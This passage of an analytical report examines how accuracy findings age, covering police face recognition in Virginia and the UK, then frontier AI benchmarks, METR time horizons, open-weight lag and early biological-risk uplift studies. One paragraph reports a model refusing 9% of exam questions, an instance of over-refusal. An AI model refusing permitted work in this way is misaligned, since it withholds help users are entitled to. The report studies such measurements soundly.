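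Virginia's directive addressed one weakness of NIST's tests, that companies submit prototypes, by telling every agency to confirm with its vendor that it used the exact algorithm that met the standard. The State Police's experience suggests that this could be difficult. Its 2022 report listed the algorithm as RankOne-014 and explained that updates happened automatically during routine maintenance, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The reports for 2023 and 2024 both listed version 2.4.4 of the product, but one gave its NIST label as "RankOne-01" and the other as "RankOne-015". The first label may be a typing error, but a reader could not be sure which NIST result to look up.

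The statute refers to the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which NIST renamed a year after the law passed. Officials kept using the old name, which caused no apparent problems.

### A law with almost no recorded use

The 2022 law required police to publish the number of searches, the crimes under investigation, the demographics of the people searched for, and the specific algorithms used. It also required the Department of Criminal Justice Services to report by November 2025 on how accurate identifications were across demographic groups and how to improve them. These requirements could have produced information about real searches with real police photographs, which NIST's tests do not provide.

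The department had no data to analyse because no police department in the state had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. It therefore surveyed 199 local and campus police departments and received 154 usable replies. Of those, 151 said they had not used the technology. Of the three that had, two had withheld their data to protect ongoing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report. The department made no recommendations about demographic accuracy.

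The Virginia State Police had face recognition software but recorded no searches from 2022 to 2024, and it stopped using the software in March 2024. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) again lists zero searches.

Of the 151 departments, 132 had never looked into using face recognition. The reasons they gave most often were a lack of money (67 departments), no particular reason (57) and a lack of staff (37). Difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules accounted for only eight answers. Doubts about accuracy were not among the listed options, so the survey can't show how many departments had them. But it is decent evidence that the 98% requirement was not what kept Virginia's police from using the technology. Small departments may have had little need for it or asked another agency for help, though the question did cover searches through other agencies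 and vendors.

Biometric Update reports that police in the city of Bristol started a face recognition programme later, on 1 June 2025, under a 27-page order. That was 13 months before the law expired.

Virginia's 2022 act set its own expiry date of 1 July 2026, and no new finding about accuracy triggered the expiry. By 17 July 2026 the Code of Virginia again contained the 2021 wording for campus police, which bars face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it. The whole act was due to expire, so local police are presumably under the same rule again. The contents list of the state's 2026 update for prosecutors and police includes no replacement law.

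A fixed expiry date can prevent an old standard from staying in force by neglect. Virginia's should also have given lawmakers a chance to examine how the technology had performed, but they had almost no information about the state's own use when the date arrived. The old restriction then applied again, to software far better at finding true matches than in 2021. That restriction was never based on error rates, so its return is not in itself a mistake about the data.

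News coverage could be out of date on both the technology and the law. WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster in Virginia, cited the 2019 federal study but rightly added that researchers had seen improvements since. It also wrote that police could identify people "in photos, videos, or real time". Those words match the definition in the 2021 ban, but in 2022 lawmakers had replaced that definition and prohibited tracking people in real time.

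### Wrongful arrests

The strongest evidence of harm from police use of face recognition is a small number of individual cases. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people. The true number may be higher, because a person can be arrested and released without learning that a face recognition search led police to them.

That count of nine wrongful arrests does not give a reliable error rate. The Federation reports that about 10% of US police departments use face recognition and that New York's police made 2,878 arrests from it in their first five years of use. Dividing nine by 2,878 would compare wrongful arrests nationwide with face recognition arrests in one city, and would assume that every arrest without a known mistake was correct.

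In one of the cases, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after software matched him to a poor-quality surveillance image. In another, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. More recently, a Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail on a bank fraud charge in North Dakota, where she had never been. She could not pay her bills and lost her home.

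Public accounts of such arrests rarely identify the software version. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that the system in the Williams case came from DataWorks Plus, which used components from NEC and Rank One. NEC and Rank One had both taken part in NIST's tests, but error rates can differ greatly between versions from the same developer, so knowing the supplier isn't enough to find the right one. A Michigan rule like Virginia's, which requires police to publish the specific algorithm, would have helped here.

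Each of these arrests depended on a wrong match, which better software might not have prevented. When investigators receive a fixed list of 50 candidates, at least 49 are innocent, however accurate the algorithm is. Better software can move the culprit to the top of the list if that person is in the database, but otherwise it can only change which innocent people appear.

Poor images clearly contributed in at least two cases. The pictures that led police to Williams and to Christopher Gatlin, the man who spent 17 months in jail, were far worse than the portraits and mugshots on which algorithms score above 98%. Scores from those tests are weak evidence of how accurate searches with such pictures will be. A department could have bought an algorithm that easily passed Virginia's standard and still have run the search that produced Gatlin's name.

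Police procedure is the most consistent factor in these arrests. Officers arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence. Police could have compared Woodruff's visible pregnancy with the footage, and checked whether the Tennessee woman had ever travelled to North Dakota. In each case a basic check could have stopped the arrest or at least delayed it, whatever the software's error rate. The algorithm still mattered, because officers would have had no reason to suspect these people without it.

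Adding a human reviewer is not a complete remedy. The Federation points out that software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on images that people also find hard. Witnesses can also repeat the software's error, and in some cases police made suggestive remarks that encouraged a witness to confirm its candidate. Virginia's ban on citing a match in a warrant application might not have prevented this, because officers could have cited the witness's identification instead. Requiring independent evidence, such as phone records or proof that the suspect was in the area, would address the problem more directly.

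The demographic gaps may have contributed to the large share of Black people among those arrested, but the cases can't show by how much. If false matches for Black people tend to have higher scores, a wrong candidate may look more convincing to an investigator. NIST also warns that such gaps have a larger effect when the affected group is well represented both in the database and among the people searched for. This representation depends on whom police have photographed and whom they investigate. Separating these influences would require the scores, candidate lists and database make-up for each case, as well as records of searches that led to correct arrests.

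### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The system compared customers' faces with a watchlist and alerted staff to apparent matches. Staff who received false alerts confronted customers, told some to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, barred the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance in its stores.

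NIST uses the case as an example of false positives in practice and quotes the Commission's finding that the system produced "thousands of false-positive matches". That number alone does not prove the software was bad. If a store has 1,000 people on its watchlist and 500 customers a day, an algorithm with a false match rate of one in a million would produce a false alert about every two days. Across 200 such stores, there would be more than 36,000 false alerts a year. Even if one person on the list visited each store every day and the system always detected them, about a third of alerts would be false.

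A demographic gap can make this much worse. If the customers and the people on the watchlist all belong to a group whose false match rate is ten times as high, the same store should expect five false alerts a day, and about five in six alerts would be false. A store manager who saw only the overall miss rate would have no warning of this.

The Commission found higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation. Many of NIST's tests found gaps in the same direction. The Commission's finding doesn't show how much the software contributed, because watchlist size and picture quality may also have differed between stores. Rite Aid also placed the technology mostly in non-white neighbourhoods, so even an algorithm with equal error rates would have exposed non-white customers to more false alerts.

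Rite Aid was clearly responsible for several of the failures. It used low-quality images, trained its staff poorly and deployed the system without proper safeguards. Unlike detectives with a list of candidates, shop workers had to respond to an alert while the customer was still in the store, so they had little time to look for other evidence.

The eight years of use include the period when face recognition improved fastest, so no single error rate could describe all those years. The best search algorithms of 2020 missed far fewer people than those of 2012. But the Commission's case concerned false alerts and the company's conduct, and those events remain evidence of the harm poor deployment can cause, even when the software is obsolete.

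## The UK Police National Database: a 2020 algorithm tested in 2025

Reports of wrongful arrests in the United States rarely identify the software version. In Britain, the version used by police nationwide is known because the government published a test of it in December 2025. The software dated from 2020, and the vendor had released several newer versions since. In the test, it produced far more false positives for Black and Asian people than for white people at one setting, and none for anyone at a stricter setting. Police chiefs had ordered a stricter setting in 2024 but reversed the decision a month later because the change gave them fewer suspects.

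### How police search custody photographs

The Police National Database lets UK police forces share intelligence. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, added face search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs, which they take of people they detain.

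An officer starts with a picture from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media account. The software searches the custody photographs for similar faces, and a trained operator examines the candidates it returns. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and considers the other evidence. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it happens after the event, unlike live systems that scan people as they pass a camera.

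The database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Cognitec released that version in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time of the government's announcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. One upgrade in between replaced the component that finds faces in a picture. Version 5.5 was fairly new when the Home Office upgraded the database in 2021, but about five years old when the test results came out.

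### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test using photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and young police cadets. Some photographs imitated custody portraits, and others were selfies or pictures from phones and digital cameras. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, searched for the volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 images. Nearly all were London police custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each of six groups, Asian, Black and white women and Asian, Black and white men.

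The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in the gallery. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own portrait left out, so anyone the software returned was a false positive. The table shows how the results of both sets of searches changed with the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
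|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures people usually quote come from the 0.80 row. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the standard error of their 9.9% rate is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for similar people and photographs could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%.

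The false positive rate for white volunteers is even less precise relative to its size. Its standard error is as large as the rate, as it would be if there had been a single false positive. The ratio between the rates for Black and white people at this threshold is about 140, but two more errors of the same size among white volunteers would cut it to about 46. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size, because chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in 1,000 such tests.

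The false positive rate of 5.5% for Black people combines very different rates for men and women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, lower than the 5.3% for Asian men. The rate also varied with age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. Biometric Update listed older people among the groups with higher error rates, but the laboratory found that their false positive rate was lower.

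### Why the threshold changes the conclusion

Wrong candidates tended to get higher similarity scores when the search photograph showed a Black woman than when it showed a white person. With the threshold at 0.80, many wrong candidates scored above it in searches for Black women, but almost none did in searches for white people. At 0.90, no wrong candidate scored above the threshold, so the false positive rate was zero for every group.

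The laboratory considers a system equitable if the groups' results are the same, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they don't matter in practice for the people affected. On false positives, the Cognitec software passed at 0.90 and failed at 0.80. At 0.85 the differences were too small to be statistically significant in a test of this size, but a test with more volunteers might have confirmed that the 1.2% rate for Black women really differed from other groups' rates.

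The table also shows that when the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the absolute gap between Black and white people fell from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but the ratio between their rates rose from about 4 to about 140. The higher threshold still protects Black people in the database, because far fewer of them appear as wrong candidates.

A stricter setting misses more true matches, and the share missed differs between groups. At 0.90 the software found 98% of the true matches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match mainly harms the investigation and the victim, while a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect. Choosing a threshold means weighing those harms against each other, which can't be done from error rates alone.

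The people at risk from a false positive are those whose custody photographs are in the database. Wrong candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph, so the risk to each group also depends on how often police search for its members. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong candidates when the laboratory gave all groups equal weight, and 9% when it weighted the searches to match police arrest figures. Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests, so they were still heavily overrepresented, partly because the test gallery contained a large number of Black women.

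The real database is about 100 times the size of the test gallery. If the formula for searches applies and the mix of people is the same, an overall false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million photographs. The real mix is different and Cognitec's software may not scale this way, so 19% is not a forecast. But a threshold that looked safe in the laboratory could still produce many false positives in police searches.

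### Who knew about the bias, and when

The sequence of events below draws on official statements and on *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, in which Wilding and Boffey described internal police documents seen by the news organizations Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Home Office updates the database's search algorithm |
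| 2022 | Home Office tests find seven times as many correct matches as before, but more false positives for women than men and differences between racial groups |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions independent testing |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn that the laboratory has found bias; the National Police Chiefs' Council then orders a higher threshold |
| One month after the order | The council reverses it after forces complain |
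| Late November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the laboratory's report |
| The following week | Wilding and Boffey reveal the earlier reversal |

The Home Office therefore had evidence of differences between groups in 2022, and police chiefs had the laboratory's finding about 15 months before the public did. At recent rates, police probably ran at least 300,000 searches between the reversal and the announcement.

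In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports similar criticism from the association of elected police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces. The association said that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards, and that others had known about the failures but had not told the affected communities.

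According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would have given an investigator anyone to look into.

That loss can support either side of the dispute. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. If police made a similar change, losing three quarters of their results could mean that most of the missing candidates were the wrong people, and the higher threshold was working. It could also mean that blurry crime scene pictures get much lower scores than volunteers' portraits, so the software was discarding correct matches too. The published figures can't show which, because they count searches that returned someone,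 whether or not it was the right person. To find out, police would have had to run the same searches at both settings and track which candidates turned out to be right.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office had said that, at the operational setting, the software found the right person in "over 99%" of test searches when that person was in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate. Police were therefore probably using a setting with substantial gaps in false positive rates between groups, and the rate for Black women may have been higher than the published 9.9%. When the Home Office listed its response to the findings, it left out the higher threshold and the decision to reverse it.

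### Human review as a defence

The Home Office and police argued that the algorithm makes no decisions. Officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for evidence elsewhere before acting. After the test, police reissued the training and guidance that explain this. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

The best argument for the police's choice of a low threshold is that a high one could let criminals go unidentified, while a low one mainly takes up reviewers' time if they reliably reject wrong candidates. But the laboratory didn't test human reviewers, and their task is difficult because the software has picked the most similar faces out of millions. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) cites human error rates of 32.5% and 34% in some face comparison tasks. Supporters of the technology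 use these rates as a reason to trust software, but the rates are also a reason to doubt that people will catch the software's mistakes.

The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined these safeguards at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know matches were only intelligence, and some hadn't looked for enough other evidence before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

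These findings weaken the defence considerably, although they don't show how often review fails. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weak evidence, because inspectors found that police did not always record their searches, according to CaraComp. The police and crime commissioners said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design", the technology news site DIGIT reported. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, said in response to the inspection that policing remained committed to responsible use.

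### The replacement

The Home Office had already chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national face matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of this algorithm with the same volunteers and nearly the same gallery. Idemia uses a different score scale, on which every true match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong candidate scored above 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the software found everyone in the gallery and falsely matched nobody.

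The improvement also shows at looser settings, where both products made mistakes. At an overall false positive rate of 2%, Idemia's rates were 1.5% for white people, 2.4% for Black people and 3.8% for Black women. At a setting of 0.80, Cognitec's overall rate was slightly higher, at 2.7%, but its rates for the same groups were 0.04%, 5.5% and 9.9%. The differences between groups for Idemia were not statistically significant, so this is good evidence that the gap is much smaller, but not that it has disappeared.

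Some accounts left out the condition about settings. The Home Office wrote in its summary that police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation", but its spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm had no statistically significant bias. Biometric Update reported that the laboratory had found no differences in performance between groups. Yet when the laboratory set the threshold low enough for an overall false positive rate of 5%, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. At a very strict setting, the software found 95.3% of true matches for Black men but 90.2% for Black women.

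A perfect score also suggests that the test was too easy to reveal the software's limits. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, and the laboratory warned that scores can change with image quality. The most similar wrong person will often score higher in a database of 19 million photographs than in a gallery of 180,000. The clear gap between scores for right and wrong matches could therefore shrink or disappear in real searches.

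Police would then face the same choice as in 2024. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, officials will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and will monitor the service in use. Police can later consider changing the settings nationally as "a matter of operational policy". If investigators again complain that they get too few leads, police could move the fairer algorithm to a setting with larger differences between groups.

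### What had changed by December 2026

In December 2025 the Home Office said it would test Idemia's algorithm in operation in early 2026 and expected to put it into service that year. By early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that Idemia's algorithm had replaced Cognitec's software in the Police National Database. The inspectorate said in its November report that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That suggests the inspectors had examined the old system, but it doesn't rule out a later change.

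The available figures suggest that police hadn't returned to the strict threshold either. CaraComp, citing the inspectorate, reports 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 14% under the strict threshold and 56% before it. The figures may count searches differently, but a rise to 74% is hard to explain if police were using the strict threshold for most of that year.

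Oversight changed more slowly than the rate of searches. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that the ICO had urged police using facial recognition to improve their data governance and follow its recommendations. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, announced plans for a law on police use of the technology. The law would create an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could have made a difference in 2024 if police had been obliged to give it the test results and the threshold they were using.

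### How progress elsewhere can mislead

In the British case, recent good results could make an old system look better than it was, the reverse of the danger in much of the American debate. NIST's best search results had improved greatly by 2025, but the Police National Database was still running software from 2020 and did not benefit from that progress.

Looking up the vendor's NIST results could also mislead. Cognitec's 2024 submission falsely matched pairs of West African women aged 65 or over 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a 2018 version. The false match rate for this group, the company's highest, thus halved about every three years on average. Cognitec told Biometric Update that the 2024 submission fell between the algorithms in versions 5.5 and 5.9. Anyone who used it to judge the British database would therefore have been assessing better software than the police had.

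Cognitec also said its later versions had "significantly minimized bias". The company has an interest in blaming the problem on an old version, and a lower error rate for one group doesn't show that the gap between groups has narrowed. The laboratory didn't test version 5.9, so the British results can't show how much an ordinary upgrade would have helped.

Even a British test by the same laboratory could have given false reassurance about the national database. In 2023 the laboratory tested an NEC algorithm for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, and South Wales Police. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that the laboratory found no demographic variation in retrospective searches. The national database was also used for retrospective searches, but with a different company's algorithm.

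A standard based only on correct matches would also have missed the problem. With no threshold, version 5.5 ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches, enough to meet the 98% requirement that Virginia set for police. The old software was still very good at finding people in clear photographs, but it could score wrong candidates nearly as high as the right ones, especially for some groups.

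This weakness made the threshold dispute worse. On the test photographs, Cognitec's software could find 99.0% of true matches with a 2.7% false positive rate, or 91.9% with no false positives. Idemia's found every true match with no false positives. Police in 2024 had to choose between finding suspects and protecting innocent people partly because their software was old. Better software might not have removed that conflict on poor photographs, but would probably have reduced it.

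Police in New South Wales, Australia, also used an old algorithm, which they had licensed from Cognitec in 2011 and never updated. They stopped using it in 2025 but gave no official reason. Biometric Update suggested that vendors or regulators could require time limits in contracts, which would go further than NIST's advice to upgrade regularly. A time limit would force agencies to reconsider old software, but they would still need to test the new version and choose a threshold for it.

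### The 9.9% figure and other police systems

By late 2026, people were applying the Cognitec result to other systems. CaraComp's article of 27 November covers a Metropolitan Police pilot in which 100 officers can check a person's face with a phone app. It cites the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women as evidence about the pilot, but that rate comes from the test of version 5.5 for the national database.

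The article then combines this rate with figures from a third kind of use: an average false positive rate of 0.0003% and 962 arrests at a threshold of 0.6. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, gives these figures for the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25. The article describes the 9.9% rate as coming from a stricter setting, but 0.8 on Cognitec's scale isn't necessarily stricter than 0.6 on another company's.

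The two rates also measure different things. The Metropolitan Police's live system produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten, or about 0.5%, were wrong. Its reported rate looks much lower because it is a share of all the faces the cameras scanned. The 9.9% rate is a share of searches for people not in a gallery of 180,000 images. Subtracting or dividing the two rates wouldn't give a meaningful gap between groups.

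The laboratory's 2023 test of NEC's algorithm is more relevant to phone checks, and found no demographic variation in them. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that South Wales officers used NEC's NeoFace for their phone checks in 2025. The laboratory has separately tested Corsight's Apollo 4 live system, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. The 2023 NEC result can't show whether the London pilot is fair, because it was three years old when the pilot began and the version or threshold may have changed.

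## Frontier model tests, 2024 to 2026: benchmark scores and biological risk studies

A three-year-old test result is weak evidence about a police face recognition app, and it would be even weaker evidence about a frontier model. Some frontier model tests lose their value within months because models score so high that there is little left to measure. As face recognition improved, old findings mostly made current products look worse than they were. But when models improve at something dangerous, such as helping someone make a weapon, old reassuring results tend to make them look safer than they are.

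### How fast benchmark scores rise

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan and colleagues, introduced a set of difficult academic questions, some with images, that now numbers 2,500. They meant it to be the last broad academic test of its kind with fixed answers. The best model in their paper, published in January 2025, answered 8% correctly. By November 2026 the best score was 74.2%, from a model that could use tools, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of that model.

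The share of wrong answers thus fell from 92% to 25.8% in about 22 months. By the halving-time formula used for face recognition, errors halved every 12 months. The best face search algorithms improved almost as fast between 2014 and 2018, halving their misses every 11 months. Their progress later slowed, and progress on this exam will probably slow too. Two more years at the same rate would put the best score at about 94%, which may be higher than the questions allow.

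The starting score was low partly because Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models of the time had got wrong. An equally capable new model that got different questions wrong would have scored somewhat higher.

The two scores also come from different conditions, since the models of January 2025 worked without tools and Claude Fable 5.2 had them. A summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, gives scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code. Tools therefore removed a little under a fifth of that model's errors. If they helped Claude Fable 5.2 proportionally as much, it would have missed about 32% of questions without them, and the halving time would be 14 months. A model with web search may also find the exam's answers online. In the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic blocked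 sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers.

Faulty questions push the estimate the other way. If one official answer in ten is wrong, a perfect model would score about 90%. Avoidable errors would then have fallen from 82 percentage points to about 16, and the halving time would be nine months. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this set in October 2026, but that score can't extend the old series because the questions are different.

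A developer's safety rules can also lower a model's score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in an independent test and still scored 53%. Its standing dropped significantly in independent tests that counted refusals as failures. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the model didn't know an answer or refused to give it.

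Scores on other benchmarks have risen faster. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reports that model scores on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months. The error rate halved in five to six months. The test uses only 60 photographs from three pieces of furniture, so it is poor evidence about progress in general, but a policy paper that quoted the 28% score would have been badly out of date before most legislatures could hold a hearing on it.

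### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results, which one can write as:

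probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all jobs of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

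METR's first data, released in March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). A revision in January 2026 added longer tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. At that rate, a year-old measurement understates the current horizon by a factor of eight, compared with a little over three if the doubling time is seven months.

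METR's time horizons for individual models are less certain than the rate at which horizons are growing. In the revised task set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the figures with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's results are therefore safer to cite for how fast models improve than for what a particular model can do.

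Even the rate needs careful interpretation, because a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take half an hour, but above half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A model could therefore multiply its horizon between two and 30 minutes with only a modest gain in ability. Recent models are well past that range, so this affects the early part of METR's trend more than the latest figures.

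By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had only a few dozen very long tasks, and making more meant finding people to spend days on each. NIST, by contrast, could keep using its mugshots when the best algorithms missed one person in 500, because it had millions of photographs in which to count the remaining errors. METR's page also lacked figures for several recent models at the time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to test every release.

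METR published an update with much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The update also covers more open-ended work, where models did worse. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Developers can train models more easily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than on work where success is vague or slow to confirm. A doubling time from software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how quickly findings age in other fields, such as laboratory biology.

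### How soon open-weight models catch up

Policy on dangerous abilities also depends on who can obtain a model. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can add safeguards or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and keep it, so the developer cannot withdraw it.

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had measured a shorter average lag across all abilities, four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months for a slightly older pair of open models, and at six to ten months through most of 2025. Because the ranges overlap and the tests differ, it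 is unclear whether the gap was still narrowing by autumn.

A reassuring finding about open models holds for only a limited time. If closed models acquire a dangerous ability in January, a government that relies on the weakness of open models has perhaps until summer to respond. If it waits for a study of the open models themselves, it will probably get the answer after people have downloaded them.

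### Two early studies of biological risk

Research on whether chatbots help people make biological weapons shows how such a finding reaches policy. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published the first of two influential experiments in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of three researchers played attackers, with each team assigned one of four invented scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two chatbots, in the versions available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

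Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the result for a plan that is strong on one measure and very weak on the other. Scores of 9 and 1, for example, combine to 3, while an ordinary average would give 5.

The experiment found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot. The news site DailyAI reported that the chatbot teams' plans were marginally less viable and that no team produced a workable one. But with only four teams in the comparison group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. For future work, they suggested including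 more researchers and more models, among other improvements.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a larger experiment at the end of the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use OpenAI's GPT-4 model. On a 10-point scale for the accuracy of their written answers, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results are only weak evidence that GPT-4 helped, or that it helped experts more than students.

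Neither study asked anyone to do laboratory work, and Walsh (2024) objected to this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Walsh quoted RAND's conclusion that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of biological attacks by terrorists or other non-state groups, and thought it might overstate the results because the teams had only produced plans. The conclusion also lacks a date, which the finding needed. The report itself was more careful, stating that planning such an attack was "currently" beyond what the models could help with, that the study had not measured how far beyond, and that continued monitoring would be prudent. Mouton said publicly that future models might close the gap.

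### From the studies to advice on open models

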